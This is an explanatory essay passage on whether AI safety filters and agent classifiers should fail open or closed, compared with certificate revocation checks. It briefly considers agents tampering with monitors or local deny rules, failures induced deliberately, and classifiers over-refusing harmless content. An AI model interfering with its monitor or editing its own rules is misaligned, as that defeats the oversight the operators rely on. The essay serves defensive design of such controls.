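A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows how far a shared fault can spread, although it did not involve an AI filter. Two weeks earlier, Google had added new code to Service Control, which checks requests to Google's services against quotas and other policies. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part lacked proper error handling and never ran during the gradual rollout because only a certain policy change would trigger it. When such a change arrived, customers' requests to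 Google Cloud and Google Workspace began to fail.

The outage also disabled tools for detecting and reporting it. According to Google's report, reposted by the software company Ventrata, Google took about an hour to publish its first notice because the outage had brought down its status page. Some customers received no warning because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud. Users could still tell something was wrong because their requests stopped working. When a safety filter fails open, users see nothing wrong, and the operator may not find out if the filter's alarm runs on the same service that failed.

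OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. It is less of a problem for a filter to share a service with the model than with another filter, because if the model goes down too, there are no answers to check. When Claude Code's usual classifier model is unavailable, the model that runs the agent often does the checking instead. The agent and its classifier may then share blind spots, but an outage of that model would stop both.

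### Where filters differ from certificates

An AI company can usually choose to fail closed without waiting for the rest of its industry. Browser makers, by contrast, depended on hundreds of responders they did not run, and would have had to switch to hard-fail together. A company that runs both the model and the filter can add capacity, test the connection between them and decide what happens when it breaks. A developer using OpenAI's Guardrails library can turn on its strict mode with one setting. Competition still matters, because a user refused by one chatbot can open another.

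This advantage shrinks when other companies' software sits between Claude Code and the model. Anthropic warns that a customer's gateway, a program that relays requests to the model, can truncate or rewrite a response so that Claude Code cannot read the safety verdict. Company networks and captive portals interfered with OCSP in a similar way, but here the customer often controls the gateway and can repair it.

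A larger difference is that nobody can work out a filter's answers in advance. CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Mozilla, but record them in public logs, so Mozilla can look up the status of each one before any browser needs it. A filter has to judge text that may never have existed before. Its answer may also depend on context, because a question about poison is more worrying after a threat than in a conversation about a crime novel.

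Filters also make mistakes routinely, even when they are working properly. A revocation check reports a decision that the CA has already made, and when GlobalSign's responder once reported the wrong one, it was because of a fault. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested several safety classifiers on 7,232 prompts. Some caught more of the unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. Pan reports that widely used systems block from well under 1% to over 25% of harmless content, depending on the test.

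These errors can matter more than random outages. Suppose the filter in the invented example misses 10% of the harmful requests it checks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Each month, it would let through about 100 harmful requests and block about 10,000 harmless ones. If failures are random, failing open lets through only one more harmful request, while failing closed blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones. The operator would then gain much more from a better classifier than from changing the failure policy. But if failures coincide with misuse, failing open lets through all 1,000 harmful requests, ten times as many as the filter would miss by mistake.

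An unchecked certificate is usually harmless, and an unfiltered answer often is too. In one of Artificial Analysis's test sets, which contains 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, people had labelled only about 7% of the prompts toxic. That figure is only a rough guide, because the set dates from 2023 and its users may not resemble those of a current product. A toxic prompt also does not always get a harmful answer, because the model's training may lead it to refuse. Still, 7% is well above the share of certificates in use on the web that were revoked, which was under 1% even after Heartbleed.

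The person at risk may be different too. When a browser accepted a revoked certificate, the user was the victim, so it made sense to warn them and let them decide. If a user asks a chatbot for help in hurting someone else, warning the user that the filter is down doesn't protect the other person. Asking the user to decide is more useful when an agent might damage the user's own files.

### Requiring a verdict before release

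Must-Staple made a website supply proof that its certificate was good, and the browser refused to connect without that proof. Under the same rule, an AI system would not show the user an answer or run an action until its filter returned a verdict.

Claude Code already does something close to this for actions that need review. It can have Anthropic's server review them in the same exchange that produces the model's response, so the verdict arrives with the response, much as a stapled OCSP response arrives with a certificate. If the server gives no verdict on an action, for instance because its check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. If the server does not review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. Tiemann similarly wanted Firefox to try a second source before reporting a failure.

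The main obstacle to Must-Staple was that it needed support from several industries at once. Claude Code largely avoids this problem because Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the server that reviews its actions.

But the tolerance for outages disappears too. A website could fetch one OCSP response and show it to every visitor for days, so a short responder outage did no harm. A filter's verdict applies only to the content it has examined. In Anthropic's design, for example, if another program alters an action after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the action for lack of a verdict. An operator could store verdicts for prompts that many users repeat, as Pan suggests, but most conversations would still need new ones, so a filter outage would stop them almost immediately. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can end the agent's turn.

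The same property prevents the replay attack that weakened stapling. A user cannot reuse an old verdict for a new request if the system ties each verdict to the exact content.

For a chatbot, the requirement also delays the text of every answer, even on days when the filter never fails.

Anthropic makes an exception for subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent delegates tasks to. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's work and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This policy fails open but makes the missed check visible. The subagent's actions have already gone through the ordinary checks, and the main agent's next actions will too, which reduces the risk. The note is still weaker than a refusal because the main agent might not follow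 it.

### Keeping rules and classifiers on the local machine

A pushed revocation list lets a browser reject a certificate without contacting a server. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is a deny rule, which a user or company writes in advance to forbid a particular tool or command. Claude Code applies these rules before it calls the classifier, so they still work when the classifier is down. They also apply in the mode that skips nearly all other checks.

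When a user needs a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which stays in the settings, over an instruction given in conversation. If the user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading its changes. But the classifier has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation to save space.

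Such rules cover only what their writers foresaw. Nobody can list every harmful command in the way that CRLite can list nearly every revoked certificate, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can sometimes run a command in a form the rule does not match. A small classifier on the local machine could recognise more variations. Pan suggests using one, or screening for simple text patterns, as a fallback when the main filter is unavailable. Unlike CRLite, either fallback gives approximate answers, and a smaller classifier will probably make more mistakes than the main one.

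Local data can also go out of date. A Google network failure in July 2025 offers a distant parallel. According to Google's account, reposted in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, part of a network lost contact with the system that controlled it. Google had designed the network to fail open, so it kept running on its last known layout and began to lose data only when the layout changed. A local blocklist would similarly remain useful through an outage until somebody needed to block something new. How quickly a local classifier went out of date would depend on how quickly people found new ways around it.

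Storing the rules locally is a disadvantage if the agent controls the machine. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi network could delay updates to Chrome's list but could not edit the copy on the user's laptop. An agent might be able to edit rules stored on the computer where it works. A chatbot company can keep a classifier beside the model, where users cannot reach it, but a company running a powerful agent would need to protect the rules from the agent or enforce them on another machine.

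### Permission that lapses

A short-lived certificate stops working unless the CA keeps renewing it. An operator could likewise give an agent access for a limited period, and a separate service would renew it only after the monitor had reviewed the agent's recent work. If the monitor failed for any reason, including interference by the agent, the access would expire.

Suppose an operator grants an agent access for ten minutes and renews it every five. The agent could keep working through any monitor outage shorter than five minutes, but would have to stop within ten minutes of the last successful review. An agent that acts every three seconds could still take 200 actions in that time. Even ten minutes may therefore be too long for an agent, although a few days of exposure may be acceptable for a website's certificate. Irreversible actions would still need individual checks.

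Some permissions in Anthropic's Claude Code lapse after a single use. If the classifier blocks a destructive action and the user then approves it, the approval normally covers only that action. When a command in a restricted environment needs to reach particular internet addresses, Claude Code allows access to them only for that command. Limiting permission by number of actions suits agents better than limiting it by time, because the number of actions allowed doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

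OpenAI sets a time limit at a later stage, after a process has been flagged. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The process therefore stops by default, even if the team is distracted or overworked. But the time limit starts only when there is an alert, so if the monitor is down, the process continues. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another monitor that can pause a long session until the user decides whether to continue, which also depends on the monitor working. If the agent instead needed permission that expired unless the monitor renewed it, the agent would stop when the monitor failed.

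The comparison with certificates breaks down partly because of how expiry is enforced. An expired certificate fails because other people's browsers reject it, and a thief who has stolen its private key has no control over those browsers. The expiry of an agent's permission needs similar outside enforcement, such as a server that stops accepting the agent's credentials. A timer on the agent's own machine would be much weaker.

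Stopping an agent can also cause damage. An agent that loses access while moving a company's records may leave them split between the old location and the new one, whereas a website with an expired certificate becomes unreachable but is otherwise unharmed. The operator would need to divide the agent's work into steps that are safe to interrupt, or leave the agent just enough access to undo an unfinished step.

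### The best case for failing open

Failing open makes most sense when failures are accidental, most requests are harmless and a bad answer does little damage. Pan gives the example of a coding assistant whose output filter mainly catches passwords and other secrets accidentally left in code. Running the assistant without the filter for ten minutes may be better than stopping every programmer's work. The operator could keep the unchecked answers, scan them afterwards and tell anyone affected.

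Failing closed also makes a product less reliable because, as with hard-fail, users need both the model and the filter to be up. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, monthly downtime doubles from about 43 minutes to 86. For some users, this is more than an inconvenience. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatric sessions that clinicians had to document. The complaint is unverified and concerns a filter that was running, but under a fail-closed policy, a filter outage would block transcripts for every clinician using such a service.

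After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control so that requests could continue if one of its checks failed. This is good evidence that a large operator can regret failing closed. It is less relevant to safety filters, because a customer who briefly exceeds a quota does far less harm than an agent that deletes a company's data.

Pan adds that attackers can exploit a system that blocks requests. In research Pan cites, attackers caused a widely used safety classifier to reject more than 97% of the affected requests, even though the requests were harmless. Systems that fail open share this weakness. They would have blocked those requests too, because the classifier was running and returned the wrong verdict.

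### The best case for failing closed

The case for failing closed is strongest when the agent or user can cause the filter to fail, because a larger share of the refused requests are then harmful. When failures are random in the invented example, a filter that fails closed refuses 999 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. This is justified only if allowing the harmful request would be at least 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A rude joke is unlikely to be that bad, but serious help with a weapon or the loss of a company's only copy of its records easily would be.

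Operators can also limit the disruption from failing closed by doing so only where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Most file reading and most edits in the user's working folder bypass the classifier. If the classifier fails, Claude Code denies the riskier actions, but the agent can continue much of its ordinary work. A hard-fail browser, by contrast, had to load the whole site or refuse it.

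A person can sometimes take over when the filter keeps refusing. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits the harm from a classifier that misunderstands the task, and the user can judge each action with knowledge the classifier lacks. When the agent is running unattended, no one is there to ask, so Claude Code keeps refusing the blocked actions and lets the agent continue with whatever else it can do. The user may return to an unfinished task, but the agent won't have completed it by taking an action the classifier refused.
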